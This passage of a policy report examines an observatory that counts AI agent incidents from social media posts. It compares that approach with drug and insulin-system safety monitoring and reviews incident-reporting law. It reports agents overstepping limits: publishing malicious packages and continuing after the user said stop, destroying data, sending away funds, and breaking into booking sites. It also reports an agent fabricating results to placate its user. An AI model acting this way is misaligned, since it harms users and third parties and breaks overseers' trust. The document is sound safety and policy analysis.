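3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post and its images and awards 0 to 9 points for the strength of the evidence. To get 5, a post must include a transcript or screenshot that looks more like scheming-related behaviour than an ordinary mistake. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
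4. **Merging.** Software groups posts with similar summaries, then combines groups that mention the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. After a review of every group with three or more posts, 698 separate incidents were left.

The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", which overstates what they are. The screening model had only flagged them as possibly relevant, and about one in 205 later scored 5 or more.

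People did little of this work. Two experts scored 52 posts to test the candidate models, and researchers read the highest-scoring incidents and some others of special interest. The paper calls the review of duplicates manual, but its software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 under "manual review", so it is unclear how much of that review a person did. Most of the 698 incidents were probably included on the scoring model's judgement alone.

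### What the posts describe

The highest score, 8, went to MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5. Most of the harm was minor or easy to undo. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed a system holding two and a half years of student work. Another agent, which controlled a store of cryptocurrency, sent about $270,000 of it to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that.

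The search also found an incident missing from the AI Incident Database's OpenClaw page. An OpenClaw agent suggested creating dummy packages on NPM, a public registry of JavaScript code, for educational purposes. It obtained its user's credentials, published malicious packages on the live registry, and continued after the user told it to stop. The user couldn't remove the packages because the agent had caused a problem with two-factor authentication. The evidence was an email exchange with a malware expert. Under the Observatory's rules, a post without a transcript should score 0, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that this one is an exception.

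The paper does not give the share of incidents that involved OpenClaw or other open-source agents. Three of its roughly two dozen examples involve OpenClaw, but the researchers picked them to illustrate kinds of behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate the share. The scoring model records the language model and the AI company named in each post, but has no separate field for the harness. A rough count should still be possible because the merging software searches for 20 product names, including OpenClaw, though it would miss anyone who wrote only "my agent".

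The Observatory's definition also leaves out much of what can go wrong with an open-source agent. The scoring instructions exclude deliberate misuse by people, which probably rules out most malicious skills. They also exclude ordinary errors and tell the model to assume one when in doubt. If the bookkeeper's agent sent its threat because it had lost a payment record, a post about the threat should score no more than 1.

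The line between misalignment and ordinary failure is hard to apply consistently. Summer Yue attributed her agent's behavior to an instruction it lost when its harness shortened the conversation. That sounds like an ordinary memory failure, yet her case counts as misalignment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is blurred. The distinction matters for research on scheming but much less for detecting harm, since the emails are lost in either case. The same software could collect both kinds of failure with different scoring instructions.

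### Errors in scoring and merging

To choose a scoring model, the researchers compared nine language models with the two experts on the 52 test posts. They measured agreement beyond chance with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and their consensus. This does not quite show that the model is a better judge than an expert, because the consensus was usually an average of two people's scores, which is steadier than either score alone.

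The test posts also differed from those the model would normally score, because the researchers chose them to include every kind of behaviour they had found, whereas nearly all the posts that reach the scoring stage are irrelevant. If the model wrongly gave 5 points to one post in a thousand, a test on 52 posts would be very unlikely to reveal it, but the errors would add about 180 false reports to the collection, a fifth of the 895. The scanners that check OpenClaw skills produced many false alarms for the same reason.

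A constant error rate would not explain a rise in incidents. At a rate of one in a thousand, about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month and about 53 of the 319 in the last would be false. Without them, the count would have gone from 34 to 266, a proportionally steeper rise than the published one. Scoring errors could create a false rise only if the error rate increased, for example because the model misjudges long agent transcripts more often than short chats.

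Some of the merging decisions look wrong. The researchers split a group of five posts about the programming service Replit into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, two posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth lists failures by several agents. The database deletion appears to be the one *Fortune* covered in July 2025, almost three months before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the Observatory counts incidents by when people post about them, which may be long after they happened.

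### Whether agents are failing more often

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also checked whether people were talking more about the subject. The number of posts that passed the screening stage rose only 1.7-fold, and the number combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

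A regression over the whole period gives a more cautious estimate. Without adjustment, incidents grew by about 47% a month. When the researchers adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post, the growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008 a day, equivalent to growth of about 27% a month. Over the 120 days between the first and last months, the adjusted trend implies a 2.6-fold rise and the unadjusted one a 4.8-fold rise. Discussion volume therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the increase.

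The adjustment cannot separate a higher failure rate from greater use of agents. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in February as in October, and the same share went wrong, incidents would rise fivefold. General complaints about AI could rise much less, because many of them concern chatbots. Agent use must have grown considerably over these months. OpenClaw appeared twelve days after the study's first month ended, so it could have added to the last month's count but not the first month's. New versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's coding agent Codex also came out during the period.

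Posting habits may have changed too. Yue's post appeared in the last month, and 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts were about her case. Merging reduced those to a single incident, so the retellings did not inflate the total. But her story may have prompted other operators to report their own incidents. These would add genuine incidents to the data, and the adjustment would not remove them if they came with better evidence than the usual complaints. Comparing the daily counts just before and just after 23 February, without Yue's case, would help gauge the size of this effect.

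The choice of search words could also have contributed to the rise. The list includes "openclaw", "moltbot" and "moltbook", names that did not exist in October, so the search had more ways to find an agent's failure at the end of the period than at the beginning. This probably explains only a little of the rise, because general words such as "ai" and "agentic" were on the list throughout. The need to update the list for every new agent is a more lasting weakness. It has no entry for ZeroClaw or Hermes, for example, although a post about either could still match if it also mentioned "AI".

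Faked screenshots are harder to rule out. Anyone can edit an image of a conversation, and a dramatic story about a rogue agent can attract a large audience. The scoring instructions exclude jokes, advertisements and implausible claims, but a careful forgery might pass. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection with the Yellow Card scheme, which also accepts unverified reports. But Yellow Card staff can ask the reporter for missing details, while the Observatory has no routine step for contacting the person who posted. Links to shared conversations are better evidence because users can't edit them. But these links exist mainly for chatbots, so agent failures are usually reported with screenshots.

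Even a genuine transcript may mislead readers about an agent's motive. Several of the paper's examples rely partly on an agent's confession, such as one agent's statement that it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". A language model's account of its own reasons can be as unreliable as MJ Rathbun's claim to have deployed itself. The deleted file or invented result is much firmer evidence than the agent's explanation for it.

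The total number of agent failures probably rose, because many more people were using agents and even an unchanged failure rate would produce more failures. The data do not show that a typical agent became more likely to disobey its user. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting as other possible causes, and say that calculating a true failure rate would require knowing how many interactions had no failures.

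### The figures from summer 2026

The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August 2026, according to newer figures the Centre released on 28 August. The most detailed report of these figures is *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Its headline assigns the total to 2026 alone, as does The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), which gives the total as more than 1,600. The text of the Chinese article gives no starting date, so the total may include the last months of 2025.

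| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

News reports concentrated on July's figure, which was almost double an unusually low June figure. The August record of 11.3 incidents a day was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month after March, the daily rate would have been more than six times as high by early August. Assuming the Observatory kept the same search words and scoring, the steep winter rise stopped, even though more capable agents kept appearing.

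The rate roughly halved between March and June, then doubled within a month. Changes in what people were posting about seem a likelier cause than agents becoming twice as reliable in spring and losing the improvement in July. In July and August, the news was full of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems during tests, which may have prompted users to look harder at their own agents and post what they found.

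Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases. It adds that the Observatory considers its figures an undercount, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. According to the Observatory, a growing proportion of incidents involve more serious deception or misalignment, though the news reports don't give the figure.

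Some press coverage made the incidents sound worse than they were. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes "a robot named OpenClaw" that removed a gym member from a waiting list without a request from its user and without telling him. Andrew Bird's account contradicts both details. Eastern Eye reported that he got a place in the class, but he had only moved up the list.

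The term "loss of control" may encourage such exaggeration. Researchers often use it for a catastrophe in which people can't regain control of an AI system, while the Observatory also counts an agent that edits a settings file without permission. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor recorded the press reports about July as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The incident's machine-written explanation includes "injury to persons via cyberattacks", although the Observatory had said that most of its cases caused no significant harm.

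Despite these problems, the Observatory finds far more cases than the press does. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone, all within its narrower subject. The Observatory could also be much faster. People posted about Yue's emails for 17 days from late February, but the database did not add an entry until June.

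### What drug safety learned from Twitter and Facebook

Drug regulators had already tried something similar. From 2014 to 2017 the British medicines agency led WEB-RADR, a European project in which regulators, drug companies and universities tested whether social media could reveal side effects. Patients often discuss their medicines online, and many will never send a Yellow Card, the British form for reporting suspected side effects. Software that read those discussions might find dangers missing from the official databases, or find them sooner.

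Caster and colleagues (2018) reported the project's main statistical test in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. They collected 4.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 about a chosen set of drugs, and used software to identify the drugs and symptoms mentioned. They then applied the usual measures, including the proportional reporting ratio and the information component, and checked the results against 200 side effects that experts had accepted as genuine signals. They repeated the analysis with reports from the same years in VigiBase, the WHO's database, for comparison.

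Caster and colleagues graded each method by the probability that it would rank a genuine signal above a false one, with 0.5 equal to chance. The social media methods scored between 0.47 and 0.53, while VigiBase scored between 0.64 and 0.69. At best, screening social media flagged 31 of the 200 side effects before their official dates, compared with 66 for VigiBase. They concluded that regulators should not pursue this kind of screening at the expense of other safety work. In its later recommendations, the project team saw more promise in narrow subjects that official reports cover badly, such as drug abuse and the use of medicines in pregnancy.

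Part of this result may be out of date. Software of that period struggled with slang, spelling mistakes and posts that mentioned a drug and a symptom without connecting them. Current language models handle such posts much better, so a repeat of the study might get better results. But better software would not change which side effects people choose to post about, or supply the dose and medical history that most posts leave out.

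### What a screenshot can prove

Posts about agents can contain better evidence than posts about medicines. An operator's screenshot may show the instruction, a command that deleted files and the agent's reply. If the screenshot is genuine, that one post establishes what the agent did.

The Observatory is therefore strongest at finding individual cases, which WEB-RADR didn't need to be good at. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call these cases "real-world proofs of existence", meaning evidence that behaviour known from experiments also occurs in ordinary use. OpenClaw's maintainers could try to reproduce a clear case. Like the drug data, the monthly totals are weak because they depend on what people feel like posting. Comparing how much trouble different versions of an agent cause would be even less reliable, since a screenshot of a chat seldom shows the version or the installed skills.

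The method also works for a copy of OpenClaw that runs at home on an open-weight model. No provider keeps a record, but the operator can photograph the screen and post the picture. However, the Observatory depends on one company, X, which controls access to the posts and sets its price. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest adding Reddit and GitHub, which would suit open-source agents particularly well because users of these agents already discuss faults there.

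It is less clear how anyone could act on the findings. According to The News International, the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, and governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. These measures could apply to the provider of a hosted model, but they would do little about a fork running on a private computer.

Outsiders are still hard to find this way, because the person with the transcript is usually the operator. Shambaugh was an exception, since the agent had published its attack on him. If the bookkeeper's client posted a picture of the threatening email and wrote "wtf, my bookkeeper sent me this", the search would miss it, because the post would contain an image and one of the Observatory's words for alarm but nothing about AI.

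## Home-built insulin systems and new street drugs: safety monitoring without a manufacturer

The Observatory finds only what people choose to post. In two areas of health, people have built steadier ways to monitor products that no manufacturer is responsible for. Some people with diabetes dose their insulin with free software they assemble themselves, and a European agency tracks new street drugs whose makers are usually unknown.

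### How a home-built insulin system works

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, around the clock. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness or death. An automated system has a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a program that connects them. In a home-built system, the sensor and pump are commercial products, but the patient builds the program from published code. One such program, Loop, which Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed in 2015, runs on an iPhone. It predicts the user's blood sugar from recent readings, the insulin already delivered and the carbohydrates the user has entered. It then raises or lowers the pump's background flow of insulin, usually without requiring the user's confirmation.

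Patients and their families had automated insulin systems years before any company sold one, according to the review *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the open-source developer Dana Lewis. The earliest, OpenAPS, ran on small computers that users assembled from ordinary parts. AndroidAPS brought its dosing method to Android phones, and Trio and iAPS brought it to iPhones. Loop uses its own method. A fault in the OpenAPS method could therefore appear in several programs, just as a fault in OpenClaw could appear in its forks.

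Using commercial sensors and pumps in a home-built insulin system voids their warranties, and a German legal review in 2018 concluded that the manufacturers are not liable for this use.

### Reporting faults to volunteers

A Loop user who sees an odd dose can follow the steps in the *Troubleshooting Overview* in LoopDocs, the project's manual. The user takes a screenshot and exports a Loop Report, a text file that records the program's actions and state. The user then searches the project's issues on GitHub and, if someone has already reported the fault, adds to that report instead of opening another. Questions that don't concern the code go to a chat service or to Facebook groups. Every post should give the versions of Loop and the phone's operating system, and users should post in only one place because the same volunteers read all of these channels.

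These simple rules deal with duplicates and missing version numbers, two of the problems that make reports about agents hard to use. Loop users also tend to have good records. Many send their readings to Nightscout, a free program that lets them scroll back through the previous 48 hours. They keep these records to manage their diabetes from day to day, so the evidence already exists when something goes wrong.

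But nobody counts injuries on a forum for fixing software. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Open source automated insulin delivery* that severe low blood sugar had "without doubt" occurred in people using home-built systems and that there was no mechanism to report it. The second claim was too strong for the United States, where anyone could report to MedWatch, the FDA's general reporting programme. Two of the five authors also worked for Roche and Dexcom, which make diabetes devices. But the paper was right that nobody had set up a way to collect reports of harm from home-built systems in particular.

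They proposed an open database that would take reports from users and clinicians, use standard terms for each kind of harm and publish the combined results almost immediately. It would also cover people who had stopped using a system. OpenAPS users already donated their data, but only from periods when the system was running, so the collection could not show how people had fared before they started or why they stopped. Any collection of agent logs would have the same gap, because an operator who uninstalls the agent after something goes wrong stops producing logs.

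Volunteers can't recall a program from other people's phones, but the developers of AndroidAPS have partly made up for this by making each version expire. According to AndroidAPS's *Release notes*, the program warns its user weekly at first, then every three days and finally every day. After the expiry date it stops full automation. The notes are inconsistent about which functions remain. One passage describes a mode that can only suspend insulin when blood sugar is low, and another describes "Open Loop", in which the user decides on each dose.

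The expiry date doesn't take effect on a phone without an internet connection, and anyone who can edit the code could presumably remove it. The developers have also released copies of old versions for people with old phones, changing only the version check, so those users keep the automation but miss later safety fixes. One such fix, in a 2026 release, corrected the calculation of how much carbohydrate the body has yet to absorb. The release notes mention a "dangerous edge case" but give no details of harm.

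### The FDA's warning and the case behind it

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors against diabetes devices it had not authorised, including home-built dosing systems. It cited one report of serious harm.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) reports that the patient wore an authorised sensor, but an unauthorised device received its signal and used its own formula to convert it into a glucose value. The values went to an unauthorised dosing system. They were repeatedly too high, so the system delivered too much insulin, and the patient needed medical treatment. The FDA could not tell whether the receiving device had calculated the values wrongly or the dosing system had misread them. Someone investigating the bookkeeper's threatening email would have similar difficulty telling whether the harness, the model or the skill was at fault.

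*FDA warns consumers, providers of unvetted glucose management devices, systems* (Muoio) reports that the agency issued its warning not only because of the overdose but also because it had found companies selling unauthorised devices. The overdose was enough to show that an untested combination can injure someone, which is roughly what the FDA claimed, but one case could not show how often this happened or whether home-built systems were more dangerous than dosing by hand.

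The FDA knows much more about commercial systems than about home-built ones. Ferguson and Lin (2024), in *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, searched MAUDE, the agency's database of reported medical device problems, for the products of the three companies then selling such systems in the United States. They could calculate a rate of reported events for each manufacturer. The FDA can also expect a company to act. In March 2026 Beta Bionics began correcting two versions of its pump software that could leave users without automatic adjustments for high or low blood sugar. The FDA notice lists both versions, describes the danger and gives a telephone number.

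### Following 558 new users for six months

Researchers got better evidence by recruiting users themselves instead of waiting for reports. For *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) recruited 799 Americans who were just starting to use Loop and analysed data from 558 of them, aged 1 to 71. Many learned of the study while ordering a RileyLink, a small radio that Loop needed at the time to communicate with the pump.

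The participants started Loop using the community's instructions, without help from the researchers. Their data went automatically to Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software. Every week they received a text or email asking about device problems, severe low blood sugar, ketoacidosis and time in hospital. The typical participant answered 89% of these surveys. The researchers reviewed each report of severe low blood sugar and counted it only if the person was too impaired to treat themselves, had a seizure or lost consciousness.

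The researchers confirmed 51 episodes of severely low blood sugar in 35 people. The rate was 18.7 per 100 person-years, or about 19 episodes a year for every 100 people using Loop. Five episodes involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed one of the other 46 to Loop. They confirmed no cases of ketoacidosis. Participants' blood sugar was within the recommended range 73% of the time, up from 67% before.

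| | Three months before Loop | First three months with Loop | All six months with Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with at least one severe low | 97 of 545 (18%) | 28 of 558 (5%) | 35 of 558 (6%) |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years | 181 | 27.3 | 18.7 |

The fall from 181 to 27.3 is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different methods. Participants reported the earlier events from memory, and nobody checked their reports. By the published counts, just 29 participants accounted for 162 of the 247 earlier events. The share of people with at least one event is less sensitive to those few participants, and it fell by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 6.6 for events. Some of that fall could have happened without Loop, because people may be more inclined to try a new system after a few bad months, which are often followed by better ones.

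The study had no control group, and its participants were unusual. Among those who gave their income, 70% lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, and most participants had good control of their diabetes before they started. Missing data are a more serious problem for a safety study. Of the 799 people enrolled, 241 were excluded from the analysis, nearly all because they supplied too little data or none. Someone who deleted Loop after a frightening night in the first week would have been excluded. Another 62 people stopped sending Loop data later, and the researchers don't know whether they had stopped using Loop.

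Some of the authors worked for Tidepool, which was preparing its own version of Loop and planned to use the results to get it approved. Still, the paper reports that severe lows were more common than in trials of commercial systems. It suggests that weekly questions may have caught more of them, that the commercial trials supervised patients closely, or that these participants were at higher risk to begin with. Later trials of AndroidAPS have also been favourable, although one, with 16 adolescents at a camp, used a modified and locked version with far fewer settings than ordinary users can change.

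Orders for the RileyLink also helped with counting users, because its distributor could estimate from them that up to 9,000 people used Loop in early 2020 (the paper later changes this to "at least 9000"). At the study's rate, 9,000 users would have about 1,700 severe lows a year from all causes. The one event attributed to Loop would correspond to about 33 a year, but a rate based on a single event is so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere from about one to 180. Even this rough estimate is a better guide to the size of the danger than the single overdose in the FDA's warning.

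OpenClaw needs no special radio, so researchers have no shop that could help them count its operators or recruit them for a study. The nearest equivalent is probably an operator's account with a model provider, but operators who run an open-weight model don't need one.

### How one version of Loop acquired a maker

Howard Look, whose child has diabetes, co-founded Tidepool and led it for years. In 2018 Tidepool hired some of the people who had worked on Loop, according to MedTech Dive, and set out to build a version the FDA would clear for sale.

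The FDA had just made this easier. It had previously expected to review a sensor, pump and program together, and again whenever one changed. Its new scheme let it review each part separately, as the Digital Medicine Society's *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey* explains, so Tidepool could submit a program without making any hardware. Tidepool applied in December 2020 and received clearance in 2023. It credits the participants in the Loop study, whose data supported the application.

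FDA clearance brought duties that no volunteer had. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the rules for this type of program. The program must record the commands it sends, the replies it receives, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure. Such records might have shown whether the receiving device or the dosing system caused the 2019 overdose. The maker must also have a plan that divides responsibility for complaints, investigations and reports of harm among the companies whose devices are connected. The FDA lists failure to report problems to the manufacturer as a risk, alongside faulty software and insecure transmission.

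The plan is necessary because even the commercial version has several companies behind it. Tidepool developed the program, Deka Research and Development adapted it to run on its own pump, and Sequel Med Tech sells the result as twiist. Deka ran both versions through about a million simulated days to show that its adaptation behaved like the original. The results matched in 99.76% of them, and Deka traced the remaining differences to tiny rounding errors. The FDA accepted this but acknowledged in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* that it was still uncertain how the program would perform in a broader population. The agency therefore planned to order a safety study after the product went on sale. It had planned one for Tidepool's version too, but that study had not begun because the product was not yet on the market. HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available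 nationwide* reports that twiist is now available across the United States.

The copies that people had built at home still had no manufacturer, and their users depend on volunteers. Some have reasons not to switch to the cleared version, which is for people aged six and over, while the study included children as young as one. Programs based on OpenAPS can also work without the user announcing meals, which no commercial system is cleared to do, according to Lal and colleagues. Likewise, a company that sells a service based on OpenClaw isn't responsible for the bookkeeper's copy.

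### New drugs from unknown makers

The makers and sellers of street drugs don't accept complaints, and buyers may not know what the product contains. This is a particular problem with new psychoactive substances, which are, roughly, mind-altering drugs that the international drug treaties do not yet list. They include synthetic opioids, stimulants called cathinones, and synthetic cannabinoids, which act on the same receptors as cannabis.

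The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) monitors new psychoactive substances (NPS) through the EU Early Warning System. European countries reported 50 of these substances for the first time in 2025, about one a week, including potent opioids. The total under monitoring reached 1,050, according to Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week*.

Separate findings can become a warning, as in this invented case. Two men arrive at a hospital barely breathing after taking tablets that a dealer sold them as a sedative. They know only what the dealer called the tablets. A poison centre can advise the doctors on the symptoms, but nobody knows what the drug is. The hospital sends a leftover tablet to a laboratory, where staff find an opioid they have never seen before. That month, customs officers elsewhere in the country seize a powder, and a forensic laboratory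 identifies the same molecule in it. A drug-checking service, where people can have their drugs tested, then finds it in something sold as heroin.

The national focal point, the country's contact in the EUDA's Reitox network, collects findings from the hospital, the customs officers and the drug-checking service, which may know nothing of one another. Its staff can see that a sedative, an unlabelled powder and a bag of heroin all contain the same substance, and they report it to the Early Warning System. The EUDA can then tell the other countries what to look for, and a laboratory abroad may recognise the substance in a sample it had been unable to identify. If the danger is serious, the EUDA can also use its European Drug Alert System and carry out a formal threat assessment.

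Besides using data on people who fall ill, the EUDA supports a web survey of people who use drugs, tests of residue in used syringes, and analysis of city wastewater. Wastewater gives some idea of how much of a drug a city consumes without anyone having to admit to taking it. It is a rough measure of exposure, since it can't distinguish many light users from a few heavy ones, but it doesn't depend on sales figures or publicity.

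Finding fifty new substances in a year is good evidence that the network can detect new drugs, but it doesn't show how many the network misses or how many deaths its warnings prevent. Most of the harm may come from established drugs. EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market* (2026) reports at least 7,600 overdose deaths, and EUDA (2026) attributes a large share of the health damage from illicit drugs to heroin. A system that looks for novel agent failures could likewise detect them very well while familiar failures, such as deleted mailboxes, caused most of the damage.

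### Who does the vendor's work

In both cases, other people have taken over at least part of the five jobs a vendor would do. OpenClaw has some of the same substitutes, but they are weaker.

| Vendor's job | Home-built insulin systems | New street drugs | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive complaints | Volunteers on GitHub, chat and Facebook | Hospitals, poison centres, drug-checking services | Maintainers on GitHub, for faults in the software |
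| Count users | Orders for a necessary part | Wastewater and surveys, roughly | Stars, downloads and exposed installations, none reliable |
| Keep evidence | Loop Reports and shared glucose records | Samples and laboratory results | Files on the operator's machine |
| Report and warn | Volunteers, researchers and the FDA | National focal points and the EUDA | Security companies, the foundation and the press |
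| Fix or withdraw | New versions, some with expiry dates | Police and customs seizures | New versions, and removal of skills from ClawHub |

OpenClaw most resembles the insulin systems when an agent harms its own operator. Its maintainers could easily adopt Loop's reporting rules. Getting users to share their records would be harder, because a Loop user's readings are mostly about that user, while an agent's log may include other people's messages.

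Loop users also have a much stronger reason to report. A fault in the program could kill them in their sleep, and they plan to keep using it. But the person at risk isn't always the one running Loop. In the study by Lum and colleagues, 236 of the 558 participants were under 14, and presumably a parent ran Loop for most of them. Those parents would report a dangerous dose as readily as any adult user, because they care about the child it could harm. Someone who runs an AI agent usually has no such tie to a stranger it harms, such as the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list.

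For people like the gym member, the drug warning system is the better model. It can work even if the victim doesn't know the product's name and the supplier admits nothing, as long as the victim goes to a hospital and the hospital can send a sample to a laboratory. The gym member and the bookkeeper's client have nowhere comparable to go. The nearest thing to a focal point is a national computer emergency team, such as ThaiCERT. These teams pass on warnings about malicious software and break-ins, but they have little reason to investigate a cancelled booking or a rude email.

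Even if the client had somewhere to take the email, it would be much harder to analyse than a tablet. A laboratory can identify the molecule in a tablet without the dealer's help, wherever it was sold and whatever the dealer calls it. Malicious skills are the closest equivalent for agents, because identical copies of a file have the same digital fingerprint, which antivirus services can compare. But changing a single character gives the file a new fingerprint, whereas a laboratory can still identify a molecule that a chemist has altered. An email that an agent has just composed has no known fingerprint to match, and an investigator would need the bookkeeper's log to trace it to a particular version of OpenClaw.

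## Who must report under current law

Investigators could get an operator's log more easily if a law required someone to come forward. Several laws now require reports of harm from AI, and a hypothetical case shows who must report under them.

A man in Ireland runs OpenClaw at home for personal errands, with Claude as the model. He asks it to get him a pitch at a fully booked campsite. The agent finds a weakness in the website of the small firm that owns the campsite, breaks in, and copies the guest list while looking for a way to add his name. Bird's agent exploited a similar weakness in the gym's booking system, though it took no customer data.

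### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the regulator for products on sale) in the country where it happened. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, even for free.

Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition of a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident that almost led to one of these outcomes doesn't count.

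The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline depends on the harm.

| Serious incident | Time limit once the provider is aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of laws protecting individuals | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

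The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

None of this applies to the campsite case, because an agent that books holidays is not a high-risk system. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk.

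The man isn't a "deployer" either. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The bookkeeper is a deployer because she uses her agent for work, but chasing invoices isn't a high-risk use.

Article 2(12) of the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone supplies them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. The exemption therefore does not affect Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems.

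OpenClaw could become part of a high-risk system if, for example, a recruitment firm set it up to rank job applicants. The firm would then be the provider and would have to report serious incidents. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, lists the help that an original provider owes a new one, including technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. But an original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses owes none of this. Those who publish open-source tools or components, other than general-purpose models, don't have to sign an agreement to support the firm either. The firm could therefore be legally responsible for explaining a failure in software it didn't write, even if the maintainers choose not to help.

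Article 26 of the Act comes closest to dealing with a missing vendor. A business that uses someone else's high-risk system must report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's duty to report under Article 73.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Even the recruitment firm probably has nothing to report for now, because the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Under *Article 113* of the amended EU AI Act, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in a different chapter, so it should apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary,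 likewise describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III. But Latvijas Banka gives the two later dates for incident reporting itself.

The later dates are probably right in practice. The EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and it is hard to see how a provider could owe a report before those rules apply. The authorities aren't ready either. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the European Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by that summer. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had formally named their contact points, and three more had done so provisionally.

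### The companies that train the models

Anthropic, which made the model behind the man's agent, has separate duties. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that these providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This duty has applied since August 2025, and Article 73's postponement doesn't affect it. It also covers open-weight models with systemic risk, because the Act's open-source exemptions exclude them.

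The Act sets no reporting deadline in days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model companies gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. An incident involving one campsite's guest list is unlikely to be serious enough for any of these categories.

California's law, set out in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), binds frontier developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

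- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. This means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

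The campsite break-in was a cyberattack without human oversight, but it caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so Anthropic would have no duty to report it in California.

New York's definition, as published by the State Senate, has the same four parts. The state's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, so the OpenClaw Foundation and companies that rent out servers do not qualify.

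| | EU, models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
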